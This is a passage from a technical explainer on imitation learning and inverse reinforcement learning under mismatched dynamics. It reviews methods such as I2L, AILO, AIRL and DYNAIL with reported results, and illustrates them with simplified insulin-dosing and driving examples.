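2. A network called a critic learns to give high scores to the expert's states and low scores to the states in the collection. Its scores can't change too quickly between similar states.
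3. The critic scores each new attempt by averaging over its states. If the attempt scores higher than the worst one in the collection, it replaces that one.
4. The learner imitates the collection through adversarial imitation. It can match actions as well as states, because these actions worked in its own setting.
5. The process repeats with the improved learner.

The critic estimates the Wasserstein distance between the expert's states and those in the collection. This is the smallest average distance the states in one set would have to move to match the other set. If all the expert's readings are 120 and all the learner's are 160, the distance is 40, and it falls to 20 if the learner's readings improve to 140. A perfect classifier would separate the two sets equally well in both cases, so its reward wouldn't reflect the improvement.

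The mathematical justification is the inequality

E_E[f] ≥ E_B[f] − L·W(ρ_E, ρ_B),

where f is the score that the learner's training assigns to a state and action, E_E[f] and E_B[f] are its averages over the expert's behaviour and the collection, W is the Wasserstein distance, and L limits how quickly f can change. A high average score on the collection therefore guarantees a high score on the expert's behaviour too, provided the two are close. The inequality uses distances between combinations of state and action, but the expert's actions are missing, so the algorithm measures distances between states only.

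Gangwani and Peng tested I2L on four simulated robots. The learner had one demonstration of 1,000 states and stored five of its attempts. The table compares I2L with GAIfO, which matches pairs of successive states.

| Robot | GAIfO, same gravity / half gravity | I2L, same gravity / half gravity |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 5,082 / 1,518 | 5,240 / 4,155 |
| Walker2d | 3,122 / 2,995 | 4,107 / 3,547 |
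| Hopper | 2,121 / 1,683 | 2,751 / 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 / 594 | 3,320 / 1,617 |

I2L did better on all four robots at half gravity, but it still lost half its return on the Ant. With Half-Cheetah's density doubled, its return was 3,975, compared with 923 for matching single states. It also generally did better than two methods that had access to the expert's actions, further evidence that those actions are of little use under different dynamics.

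The learner can only imitate its own earlier attempts, so if it never happens to make a good one, it has nothing good to imitate. A learner treating patients would have to make a great many bad attempts on them. In experiments with no dynamics mismatch, Gangwani and Peng trained each policy for five million steps. At one insulin decision an hour, that is about 570 years of treatment, so a hospital would have to train the policy in a simulator. The policy would then match the expert's states under the simulator's dynamics, which may differ from those of real patients.

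### Finding the nearest possible step

*Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (2022) proposes AILO, which looks for the action that comes closest to reproducing each of the expert's steps. An intermediate policy, the advisor, chooses these actions, and the learner imitates the advisor. The method has three parts:

1. Before the main training, a network learns to recognise transitions like the expert's. It does this by learning to reproduce the outputs of a second, random network on the expert's transitions. The two networks agree on familiar transitions but diverge on unfamiliar ones. The score is close to 1 when they agree and falls towards 0 as they diverge.
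2. The advisor learns which action to take in each state the expert visited. Its reward is the score of the transition that the action produces in the learner's setting.
3. The learner uses adversarial imitation to visit the expert's states and take the advisor's actions there.

In the example where glucose can fall by at most 40 mg/dL an hour, an expert's patient goes from 200 to 120. The advisor would choose the dose that brings the learner's patient to 160, the closest reachable level. If the expert's records contain no reading of 160, the advisor has no training for what to do next. The learner's reward covers the whole course of treatment, so it can learn to bring the patient from 160 back to levels that the expert's patients reached.

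This longer view improved returns in the experiments. When the learner's Half-Cheetah had twice the mass of the expert's, the advisor alone earned 19% of the expert's return and the learner earned 57%. With twice the joint friction, the advisor alone earned 27% and the learner earned 82%.

Training the advisor directly would require trying different actions from each of the expert's states, but no one can put a patient or a car back into an exact state on demand. AILO instead reuses data from the learner's own attempts. It gives more weight to states that the expert visited more often than the learner did, and to actions that the advisor is more likely to choose than the learner is.

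The researchers tested AILO on five simulated robots, changing the learner's mass, gravity or joint friction by a factor of two. They used only 50 of the expert's transitions for four of the robots and 1,000 for the fifth, a humanoid. AILO learned noticeably faster than two earlier methods in eight combinations of robot and change, and about as fast as the better one in the rest. Neither AILO nor the earlier methods made much progress with the Ant at half gravity or the humanoid at double mass. On a walking robot, AILO's return fell more gradually than GAIfO's as the mismatch in dynamics grew.

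The action that brings the learner closest to the expert's state is not always the safest. Suppose a patient's blood glucose is 200 mg/dL, and the only options are no insulin, which leaves it at 200, or a fixed dose that lowers it to 50. The expert's patient went to 120. An advisor that chose the closest reading would give the dose, because 50 is 70 away from 120 while 200 is 80 away. A doctor would rather leave the patient at 200 for another hour, because 50 is dangerously low.

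### Copying the expert's bad luck

Even when the learner can reproduce every transition, the expert's states may be the wrong target. Viano and colleagues show this with the earlier three-state example. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives −1, and an agent that enters either state stays there. With γ = 0.9, reaching the good state is worth γ/(1−γ) = 9, and reaching the bad state is worth −9.

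Suppose the expert's good action leads to the bad state 10% of the time. The expert still always chooses it, and earns 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 9 = 7.2 on average. In the learner's setting the good action never fails, so a learner that copies the expert's actions earns 9. A learner that matches the expert's states has to choose the bad action 10% of the time, and earns 7.2 on average.

The expert's infusion pumps might jam for one patient in ten and leave that patient's glucose high. In a hospital with reliable pumps, a learner that matches the glucose records would leave one patient in ten untreated, because records of states alone don't show which results the expert intended and which came from something going wrong.

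The loss is larger if the risk recurs at every step, as in the earlier example of two treatments. If the expert's best treatment has a 10% risk of permanent injury per step and the learner's version has none, copying the expert's treatment earns 10, but matching the expert's states earns only about 0.5.

Viano and colleagues' Theorem 1 limits this kind of loss. It compares two learners that match states. One learns from an expert in the learner's own setting, and the other from an expert in a different setting. The difference between their returns is at most

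γRd/(1−γ)²,

with d and R as before, which is half the limit for direct copying. The reason is that a learner with the same state visits as the expert earns the same return, since the reward depends only on the state. The loss is therefore the difference between the best possible returns in the two settings, and the simulation lemma limits this difference.

In the three-state example, d is 0.2 and the theorem allows a loss of up to 18, the full range between the best and worst returns. The actual loss is 1.8. The version with a recurring risk comes closer to the theorem's limit, with a loss of about 9.5, and for very small risks its loss approaches that limit.

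These losses are relative to what the learner could have achieved. A learner that matches the expert's states does exactly as well as the expert did, whereas one that copies the expert's actions can do far worse. A hospital satisfied with the expert's results might therefore accept the loss. Viano and colleagues also propose a robust algorithm that can remove the loss in their example if its designers know how large the mismatch is.

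### When a match exists

The guarantee requires a policy that can produce the expert's state visits under the learner's dynamics. Such a policy must satisfy the flow equation for every state s':

ρ_E(s') = (1−γ)P₀(s') + γ Σₛ ρ_E(s) Σₐ π(a|s) T_L(s'|s,a),

where P₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. Visits to a state have to equal the starts there plus the arrivals from other states, with later arrivals discounted. The expert's visits and the learner's dynamics are fixed, so the only unknowns are the action probabilities π(a|s), which must sum to 1 in each state.

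Viano and colleagues give a test for whether a match exists. They write the equations as a matrix and add the required totals as an extra column. If the rank stays the same, the equations have a solution. However, the test doesn't require the probabilities to be non-negative, so it can accept a solution that isn't a policy.

Suppose we reverse the three-state example, so that the expert's good action always works and the learner's fails 10% of the time. To reach the good state as often as the expert, the learner would have to choose the good action with probability 1/0.9, or about 111%, and the bad one with probability of about −11%. These values solve the equations but are not valid probabilities. The test must therefore also require every probability to be at least zero, which a standard linear program can check when there are few enough states.

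If no policy reproduces the expert's states, the learner can only get as close as possible, and the result depends on how it measures closeness. In the reversed example, always choosing the good action gets closest and is also the best policy. But the closest option can be dangerous, as with the fixed insulin dose.

### Leaving out demonstrations the learner can't follow

A car maker may have recordings from many vehicles, including manoeuvres that its new van can't perform. Following those manoeuvres as closely as possible can be worse than ignoring them. In *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021) tested SAIL, a method that stays especially close to the demonstrated states. SAIL did worse than ordinary adversarial imitation because most of the demonstrations came from robots with very different dynamics.

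Filters are meant to give less weight to demonstrations the learner can't reproduce. Cao and colleagues count a transition as feasible if the learner has any chance of producing it. This test would exclude very few transitions in patient data, since almost any change in glucose has some small probability. The filters therefore measure how far the learner ends up from the demonstration.

In *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, Cao and Sadigh (2021) test whether the learner can reproduce a demonstration's states. They use an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the action needed to get from one state to another, and train it on random movements in the learner's environment. The learner then starts where the demonstration starts, and the model chooses an action at each step to reach the next demonstrated state. The demonstration gets a feasibility score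 of 1 if the learner's states stay within a set distance of the demonstrated ones on average, and the score falls to 0 as the distance grows beyond that. Cao and Sadigh multiply this score by a second one, based on how the demonstration's return compares with the best return from a similar starting point.

The model can be wrong about skilled driving if it has only seen random movements, and its errors add up over a long demonstration, so a feasible demonstration can get a low score. The second score assumes that nearby starting points allow similar returns, which isn't true if a wall separates them.

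Cao and Sadigh tested the method in a simple two-dimensional driving task. A car moves at a fixed speed, and the policy controls only its steering. The car must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or leaving the area. The researchers varied the dynamics by using a slow car and a fast one. Of the 1,000 demonstrations, 30% came from a good policy for the learner's own car, 60% from a poorly trained policy for that car, and 10% from a good policy for the car with the other speed. The method earned higher returns than SAIL and two methods designed for low-quality demonstrations. Because only 10% of the demonstrations had different dynamics, this is mostly evidence that the method can recognise bad driving.

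### Scoring demonstrations by trying to follow them

Cao and colleagues replace the inverse dynamics model with a separate reinforcement learning problem, which they call a feasibility decision process. A policy starts where a demonstration starts and loses reward according to its distance from the demonstrated state at each step. After training, the demonstration's weight is

w = exp((−Σₜ γᵗ Dₜ − C) / σ),

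where Dₜ is the distance at step t and σ controls how quickly the weight falls. C is the highest total reward for any demonstration, so the easiest one to follow gets a weight of 1. The learner then samples demonstrations in proportion to their weights.

Suppose again that blood glucose in the learner's patients can fall by at most 40 mg/dL an hour. The table shows the weights for three demonstrations, with γ = 0.9 and σ = 50.

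| Expert's glucose curve | Learner's closest curve | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 160, 120, 120 | 160, 120, 120 | 1 |
| 200, 120, 120 | 200, 160, 120 | 0.49 |
| 280, 120, 120 | 280, 240, 200 | 0.03 |

The filter nearly discards the patient with the highest glucose. If the learner's patients sometimes arrive with readings of 280, the learner will have almost no examples of how to treat them, even though the demonstration's general direction was right. A hospital using such a filter would need to check which kinds of patients it removes.

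Cao and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots, mostly with ten times as many demonstrations from dissimilar robots as from similar ones. Their method had the highest average return on all four. Its lead over the next best method could easily be due to chance on two robots (p = 0.12 and 0.19), but not on the other two (p = 0.03 and far below 0.001).

The method was also tested on a real robot arm that had to place a book on a shelf without hitting the books already there. The learner could use only three of the arm's seven joints. It had 43 demonstrations that used all seven joints and 5 that used the same three. The method succeeded significantly more often than the alternatives over 100 trials. However, disabling joints is a much cleaner change than switching to a different patient or driving on a wet road.

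### Demonstrations from several experts

Different drivers may pass an obstacle on different sides. A single policy can't follow both, so the feasibility decision process can give a low weight to a route that the learner could have driven. Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Dynamics Imitation Learning from Multimodal Demonstrations*, address this by grouping similar demonstrations before filtering them:

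1. A network learns to summarise short pieces of each demonstration, so that pieces from the same demonstration get similar summaries and pieces from different ones don't. The method groups demonstrations with similar summaries.
2. For each group, a separate policy learns by adversarial imitation in the learner's setting.
3. The classifier from that training shows which transitions the policy managed to reproduce. If the classifier can't tell a demonstrated transition from the policy's own, the transition gets a high weight. If the classifier is sure that it came from the expert, the weight is close to zero.
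4. The final policy learns from all the demonstrations, sampling transitions according to their weights.

A classifier that perfectly separates the expert from the learner is useless as a reward, but here it can identify transitions to leave out because the learner can't make them. It can also wrongly flag transitions the learner could make, if the policy in the second step trained badly and never learned to make them.

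In Qiu and colleagues' driving task, a car starts anywhere along the bottom of a square and has to reach the top. Two obstacles are centred at one quarter and three quarters of the width. The car loses 1 point per step and 1,000 for a collision, and gains 1,000 for reaching the top. Handwritten rules generated the demonstrations.

| Setting | Obstacle widths | Speed | Steps of demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
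| First expert | 0.1 and 0.5 | 1 | 500,000 |
| Second expert | 0.5 and 0.25 | 1 | 2,500,000 |
| Third expert | 0.25 and 0.25 | 5 | 2,500,000 |
| Learner | 0.4 and 0.25 | 1 | – |

If the widths are fractions of the square, the learner can use every gap the second expert could. Most of the first expert's gaps are blocked for the learner, and the third expert moves five times as far in each step.

The method earned a higher return than ordinary adversarial imitation and the two earlier filters. Its return fell when the researchers left out the grouping, and fell further when they also left out the filter. But two of the three experts differed from the learner only in where the obstacles were, not in how the car responded to its controls. None of the cars had tyres that could slip or brakes of limited strength.

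The Hopper results show how much a filter can hurt performance. The learner's gravity was 12 m/s². Two experts had similar gravity (15 and 9.8 m/s²), and two had much lower (2 and 1 m/s²). The table gives average returns for different mixes of demonstrations.

| Similar : dissimilar demonstrations | No filter | Inverse dynamics filter (better of two versions) | Feasibility decision process | Qiu and colleagues |
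|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 2,926 | 2,287 | 2,947 | 3,259 |
| 1 : 2 | 2,845 | 2,022 | 2,662 | 3,261 |
| 1 : 5 | 2,761 | 1,176 | 2,361 | 3,104 |

The inverse dynamics filter did worse than no filter in all three mixes. The feasibility decision process did no better than no filter in the first mix and worse in the other two. The returns often varied by several hundred points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, a designer can't assume that filtering is harmless.

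Filtering also requires extra trial and error. Qiu and colleagues trained ten policies for the driving task just to calculate the weights, and they warn that this exploration may break safety constraints on a real system.

Filtering also doesn't stop the learner from copying the expert's bad luck. In the three-state example, the learner can reach the bad state just as the expert did, so a feasibility filter keeps the failed demonstrations. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, that a feasible demonstration may not be the best the learner could do. For example, a sports car can follow a demonstration recorded in a slow lorry, but only without making full use of its better brakes and acceleration.

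### Measuring distance by what the learner can reach

The basic approach has changed little. The 2025 survey *Learning from Observation* still describes matching the states the expert visits as the way to learn from an expert with different dynamics. Newer work has improved how the learner measures its distance from the expert.

The ordinary distance between two states can be a misleading measure of how easily a learner can get from one to the other. Suppose a patient's target glucose is 120 mg/dL and insulin is the only treatment. A reading of 110 is closer to the target than 160, but insulin can lower glucose from 160 to 120 and can't raise it from 110. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* that many earlier methods based on the Wasserstein distance ignore this problem.

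The method collects a small amount of data from random behaviour, about 1% as much as the main training uses. A network trained on this data learns to predict which states tend to follow others when a policy pursues various goals. It turns each state into a list of numbers, so that distances between lists reflect how the system can move. The learner then reduces the Wasserstein distance between its own pairs of successive states and the expert's, using these lists in place of the original measurements.

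When the learner's and expert's states don't overlap, a classifier can separate them perfectly but can't show whether the learner is getting closer to the expert. The Wasserstein distance still can. Because the random data come from the learner's own setting, the distances can also reflect what the learner is able to do. Yang and colleagues report expert-level performance on simulated tasks after training on the states from a single expert demonstration.

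The new measure is especially limited in medicine. The distance between two lists of numbers is the same in both directions, so it can't fully represent a treatment that only lowers glucose. The theorem that supports the method also assumes nearly deterministic dynamics, which is more realistic for a car on a dry road than for a patient. Random behaviour is easy to collect from a simulated robot, but a hospital couldn't give patients random doses of insulin to find out which glucose levels they can reach.

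A better distance doesn't change the target either. In the three-state example, the Wasserstein distance is zero only when the learner visits the bad state as often as the expert did, so a learner that minimises it still chooses the bad action 10% of the time.

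## Can the learner infer the expert's goal and plan for itself?

A learner that matches the expert's states also reproduces bad outcomes that happened by chance, such as patients left untreated when an infusion pump jammed. If the learner knew that the expert wanted every patient's blood glucose at 120 mg/dL, it would treat them all, using whatever dose reaches that level in its own hospital. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this goal as a reward function.

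A goal should transfer better than an action because the action needed to reach the goal depends on the dynamics. In the earlier insulin example, 2 units at a reading of 200 was the wrong dose for the more sensitive patient, but the target of 120 was still right.

The trouble is that the records show the dose and not the reason for it. One reward gives a point for giving 2 units at 200, and another gives a point for being at 120. Both explain the expert's records perfectly. In the more sensitive patient, the first reward leads to 2 units and a reading of 40, while the second leads to 1 unit and a reading of 120. (This is again simplified arithmetic, not dosing advice.)

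A reward that is the same everywhere also fits, since it makes every policy equally good, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out. To rule out such answers, most researchers assume that the expert chooses partly at random but favours better actions, with probabilities

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s)) / λ),

where λ controls the randomness and the values Q and V include a bonus for it. If λ = 1 and the expert gives 2 units about 2.7 times as often as 1 unit, the two doses differ in value by 1. A constant reward can't explain that preference. But Q adds the immediate reward to the value of what follows, and the expert's choices reveal only differences in this total.

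### Two rewards that agree for one patient and disagree for another

Reward shaping changes a reward without changing the best policy. It adds a term based on a function Φ, which can give any number to each state:

R̂(s,a,s') = R(s,a) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′ leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever Φ is. An agent gains γΦ on reaching a state and loses Φ one step later, and these amounts cancel after discounting. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which no action can affect.

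Planning with a reward inferred from the expert is harmless if the reward depends on the next state that actually occurs. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) describes the problem that arises when a method instead learns a score for each state and action. The score then reflects the next state that the action produced for the expert, so the expert's dynamics become part of the reward.

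Suppose the true reward is 1 per step at a reading of 120 and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 10 at 120 and 0 elsewhere. For the expert's patient, a dose of 2 units at 200 leads to 120, so its shaped reward is 0.9 × 10 = 9. One unit leads to 160 and earns 0, and a second unit then leads to 120 and earns 9. Staying at 120 earns 1 + 9 − 10 = 0. The table gives the return from each first dose, assuming that the best available doses follow and that a patient who falls to 40 stays there.

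| First dose at 200 | Expert's patient, true / shaped reward | Learner's patient, true / shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 8.1 / 8.1 | 9 / 0 |
| 2 units | 9 / 9 | 0 / 9 |

The two rewards give identical returns for the expert's patient, but maximizing them results in opposite doses for the learner's patient, because the shaped reward is still 9 for giving 2 units at 200, although that dose no longer leads to 120.

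Ordinary adversarial training tends to produce rewards of this kind. Fu and colleagues show that if the classifier scores states and actions without restrictions, its ideal score is the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), under the expert's dynamics. This measures how good an action was for the expert compared with the alternatives, so a learner that maximises it in a new setting copies the expert's actions again.

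### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues' method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), tries to separate the goal from the shaping. It gives the classifier a fixed form,

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)), with f = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where D is the estimated probability that a transition came from the expert. Two neural networks learn g and h. The first depends only on the current state and should become the reward, while the second should absorb the shaping. After the usual adversarial training, the learner discards h and trains a new policy on g in its own setting.

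Their Theorem 5.1 gives conditions under which such a reward works under any dynamics. The true reward and the learned reward must both depend only on the state, and the learned reward must reproduce the expert's optimal policy. The dynamics of the expert's setting must also link all the states. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

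The proof shows why these conditions matter. If two rewards produce the same policy, the difference between them must be shaping, so

R'(s) − R(s) = γ Σ T(s'|s,a) f(s') − f(s)

for some function f. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the sum on the right can't either. If one dose takes a patient from 200 to 120 and another takes the patient from 200 to 160, then f must be the same at 120 and 160. When links connect every state, f is the same everywhere and the two rewards differ only by a constant, which doesn't affect any decision.

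The links can be missing even in a simple setting. Suppose a hospital records patients every morning and evening. With γ = 0.9, adding 9 to every morning's reward and subtracting 10 from every evening's doesn't change any decision, because 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. But in a hospital that can discharge patients in the morning, a learner with the altered reward would have a reason to do so.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch found that the condition on links is too weak when actions have random results. Suppose one dose always leads to a glucose reading of 120, while another leads to 80 or 160 with equal probability. These readings are all linked, but a function f that rises linearly with glucose has the same average after either dose. If all the available doses differ only in this way, the learner can't use the records to rule out shaping by f.

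Cao, Cohen and Szpruch give the exact condition: only a constant function may have, in each state, the same expected next value under every action. The links are enough if transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with independent effects as it has possible next states. Patient data would usually fail this simpler test because a few doses can lead to many different readings, but they might still meet the exact condition.

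Fu and colleagues tested AIRL on two simulated tasks with changed dynamics. In the first, a point had to reach a goal in a maze after a wall had moved. Only AIRL with a state-only reward consistently reached the goal, while the other methods followed the old route into the new wall.

In the second experiment, they trained on a four-legged robot, then disabled and shrank its two front legs. With the learned state-only reward, the robot turned around and crawled with its back legs, scoring 130 on average. This was less than half the score of 316 from training on the true reward. A policy that had imitated the original robot scored −59 and failed to move the robot forwards.

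A reward that depends only on the state can't represent an expert's preferences about actions unless the state includes the consequences the expert wants to avoid. For example, a clinician may avoid a drug because of side effects that the chart doesn't record, and a driver may dislike harsh braking even when the car stops in time. In a test without a dynamics mismatch, the Half-Cheetah scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 when the reward could also depend on actions.

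AIRL also requires running policies under both the expert's dynamics and the learner's. Its classifier compares the expert with a policy running under the expert's dynamics, and the final policy is then trained under the learner's dynamics. A hospital that received only another hospital's charts would need a simulator of each hospital.

### Learning from experts in several settings

If the reward can depend on actions, one expert is never enough. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that for any function v there is exactly one reward that produces the expert's policy and makes v its value function:

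R(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s'|s,a) v(s').

Even if the learner knows the expert's policy and dynamics perfectly, v can still be anything. With ten glucose ranges and five doses, the reward consists of 50 numbers. The policy supplies only 40 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each range must sum to 1, so the reward still has ten degrees of freedom.

A second expert with the same goal but different dynamics can help identify which reward explains the behavior. Suppose one clinician gives 2 units of insulin at a glucose level of 200 to ordinary patients, and another gives 1 unit at 200 to sensitive patients. A reward for giving 2 units explains only the first clinician, but a reward for reaching a glucose level of 120 explains both. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that two experts determine the reward up to a constant if their settings differ enough. The reward remains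 ambiguous if shaping it one way in the first setting and another way in the second gives the same result, as *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes.

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to calculate whether the requirement is met. The test uses a matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities, with a row for each combination of state and action and two columns for each state. The experts' policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix is 2n − 1, where n is the number of states, so a model whose states are ten glucose ranges would need a rank of 19.

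The condition held on a 100-square grid where one expert's moves had a random result 20% of the time and the other's 40% of the time. The researchers recovered the true reward up to a constant.

Their most important result for driving and medicine is that no number of experts is enough to determine the full reward if the state includes something that changes independently of the actions and the rest of the state. For example, a reward that adds a bonus whenever it rains leads to the same driving as one that doesn't, because the driver can't affect the weather. A patient's age and the time of day create the same ambiguity in hospital records.

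This ambiguity may not matter for choosing actions. Rolland and colleagues ask whether every reward that fits the existing experts would also produce the best policy in a particular new setting. It would if an expert in that setting could add no further information about the reward, which they can again check by comparing the ranks of two matrices.

Researchers tested this approach on a grid where the wind pushes the agent in a random direction. Four experts, each acting under a different wind pattern, were enough to find the best policy for a new pattern, although their behavior didn't uniquely determine the reward. The researchers suspect that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can blow. If so, learning a driving policy might require experts in every important kind of weather, not just two.

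Another solution is to limit the possible rewards to weighted sums of a few chosen features. In a simulated investment problem with 400 states, the researchers couldn't identify an unrestricted reward, but they could exactly identify one with three features. For insulin, the features might be the distance from the target glucose level, time spent below 70 mg/dL and the size of the dose. Clinicians can inspect such a reward more easily, but someone has to choose the features, and the method can't recover a concern that they left out.

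### How different the settings need to be

A matrix can pass the rank test because of a very small difference between settings. Errors in estimates from real records can easily be larger than that difference.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) describes an example with two states, one of which gives a reward of 1. In the first expert's setting, actions have no effect on the next state, and in the second expert's, one action has a very small effect. The settings pass the rank test, but both experts choose almost at random because their choices hardly matter. The opposite reward, which penalises the good state, therefore explains their behaviour almost as well as the true one. A learner trained on this opposite reward does badly in a third setting where actions matter.

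Insulin records could have the same problem. If insulin barely changes glucose in two groups of patients, a learner may be unable to tell from their records whether clinicians wanted glucose higher or lower. If it infers the wrong goal, it might withhold insulin from patients who respond to it normally.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with principal angles, which measure how far the possible shapings in one setting are from those in the other. They prove that if these angles are large enough and the learned reward explains both experts well enough, a policy trained on that reward will have a limited loss under any dynamics. For a single expert, they prove a weaker result that covers only small changes from that expert's dynamics. They ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could be used to train another car in another city, but their experiments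 use a grid world.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the dynamics under which the expert gives the next demonstration. The learner first collects demonstrations under each available set of dynamics, then requests another under the set it estimates would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. For example, a demonstration on a slippery road could show how a driver weighs speed against a short stopping distance, because on a dry road the driver can often have both.

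Villin and colleagues report that this method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn an equally transferable reward. They also prove that the loss across the available settings shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, assuming the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the expert is optimal with a known amount of randomness. The guarantee also requires a first phase whose length can grow with the fourth power of the number of steps in a demonstration, although a much shorter one worked in their experiments.

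This approach suits a driving simulator, where the road is easy to change but the driver's time is limited. A hospital can't change how its patients respond to treatment, but it could look for records from groups of patients known to respond differently.

### Correcting the reward for changed dynamics

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, don't try to identify the expert's goal. Their method, DYNAIL, starts with the usual adversarial reward and adds a correction for the difference in dynamics:

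η [log T_E(s'|s,a) − log T_L(s'|s,a)],

where η is a weight that the designers choose. Earlier researchers had used this correction in reinforcement learning with a known reward.

Suppose a dose causes low glucose with probability 0.05 in the expert's patients and 0.5 in the learner's. When low glucose occurs, the correction is η log(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3η. When it doesn't, the correction is η log(0.95/0.5), or about +0.6η. The correction averages about −0.8η among the learner's patients, which gives the learner a reason to avoid the dose. An action with the same effects in both settings has a correction of zero.

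DYNAIL estimates the correction without modelling either set of dynamics. One classifier takes the state, action and next state, and estimates the probability that they came from the expert's setting. With equal amounts of data on the dose from both settings, it would assign a case of low glucose a probability of 0.05/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09. The odds are 1 to 10, and their logarithm is −2.3.

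A second classifier, which takes only the state and action as input, is needed because the learner may use the dose more often than the expert did. If the learner uses it three times as often, the first classifier's odds for low glucose fall to 1 to 30, which has a logarithm of −3.4. The second classifier's odds are 1 to 3, with a logarithm of −1.1. Subtracting the second logarithm from the first gives −2.3 again, so the difference in how often they use the dose cancels out.

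The correction penalizes unfamiliar results, whether good or bad. If the event in the example were recovery instead of low glucose, the learner would receive the same penalty for a treatment that works ten times as often in its own patients as in the expert's. A large η can therefore prevent the learner from using better equipment or a more effective treatment.

The correction also requires every transition possible in the learner's setting to be possible in the expert's. If this support assumption fails, T_E can be zero, which makes the correction minus infinity. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail in simulators with deterministic dynamics, and they limit the correction to between −5 and 5. If a dose always takes the expert's patient to 120 and the learner's to 119, the learner's transition gets the maximum penalty, the same as if the learner's patient fell to 40.

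The classifiers also can't learn the effects of actions the expert never took. If no clinician in the records gave 1 unit at 200, there are no results to compare with the learner's, even though 1 unit is the right dose for the sensitive patient.

Liu and colleagues tested DYNAIL on simulated robots with 40 demonstrations for each task. For a four-legged robot, they disabled one or two of the learner's legs. All the methods learned well when no legs were disabled, but DYNAIL's advantage over cloning, AIRL and the other methods grew as more legs were disabled. It also did best in tests with broken joints, an obstacle and a low-friction floor. They ran 20 trials for each robot with disabled legs, which makes those results more reliable than comparisons based on a few runs.

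Unlike AIRL, DYNAIL doesn't need access to the expert's setting, only the demonstrations. But it needs practice in the learner's setting, and the training curves for most tasks cover a million steps. That is about 114 years of treatment at one insulin decision an hour. It is only about 28 hours of driving at ten decisions a second, but the car would be making mistakes throughout that time.

The theoretical guarantee is also less useful than it might seem, because it limits only how much the learned policy's behaviour would differ from the expert's if the policy ran under the expert's dynamics, not the loss in the learner's own setting. Liu and colleagues cite different patients and road surfaces as motivation, but they tested neither and leave real driving data to future work.

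### When the expert is wrong about the dynamics

All these methods assume that the expert knows, at least roughly, what each action will do. Suppose a nurse gives 2 units of insulin at a glucose reading of 200, expecting it to fall to 120, but the patient is unusually sensitive and it falls to 40. If the learner has an accurate model of the patient's response and assumes the nurse had one too, it will infer that the nurse wanted a reading of 40.

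Several combinations of goals and beliefs could explain why the nurse gives 2 units of insulin at a glucose of 200. The nurse might want 120 and believe that each unit lowers glucose by 40, or want 160 and believe that each unit lowers it by 20. More records of the same dose at 200 would fit both explanations equally well.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) addresses this problem by treating a person's mistakes as sensible actions under mistaken beliefs about the dynamics. The method estimates those beliefs from tasks where the goal is known, then uses them to interpret behaviour when the goal is unknown. In a hospital, a written protocol with a blood glucose target of 120 mg/dL could supply the known goal. If a nurse following it gives 2 units of insulin at 200 mg/dL, the nurse probably expects each unit to lower glucose by 40 mg/dL.

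The expert's next action can also help the learner infer the goal. A nurse who sees a reading of 40 and immediately gives sugar probably didn't want the patient to be at 40. This helps only if the records include the correction and the learner connects it to the earlier dose.

Demonstrations from several settings can make the problem worse. Suppose clinicians don't realise that some patients are more sensitive to insulin, and give everyone 2 units at a glucose of 200. A reward for giving 2 units at 200 then fits both groups, while a reward for being at 120 fits only the ordinary patients. Comparing the groups should have shown that the first reward is wrong, but because of the clinicians' mistake, it fits the data better than the second.

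Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend their guarantees to experts who aren't quite optimal, as do Villin and colleagues. Both add an error that depends on how far the expert is from optimal. The guarantees therefore cover small mistakes, but if many patients receive twice the right dose, the added error could be too large for the guarantees to be useful.

### A known goal still needs a model or practice

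Even if the learner infers the goal perfectly, it needs an accurate model of its own dynamics to choose the right actions. If the goal is a glucose level of 120 and the learner assumes that each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40, it will give 2 units at 200, as the expert did, even if its own patient responds differently. Similarly, a car that plans its braking using the friction of a dry road will brake too late to stop before an obstacle on a slippery one.

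The learner can learn the missing dynamics from a model or by practising. A car maker can practise on a closed track, where a slide does little harm. A hospital may have a simulator, but if the simulator underestimates how strongly patients respond, the policy will be based on the same error. Real practice would have to start with actions that are safe for every plausible patient, such as the small first dose described earlier.

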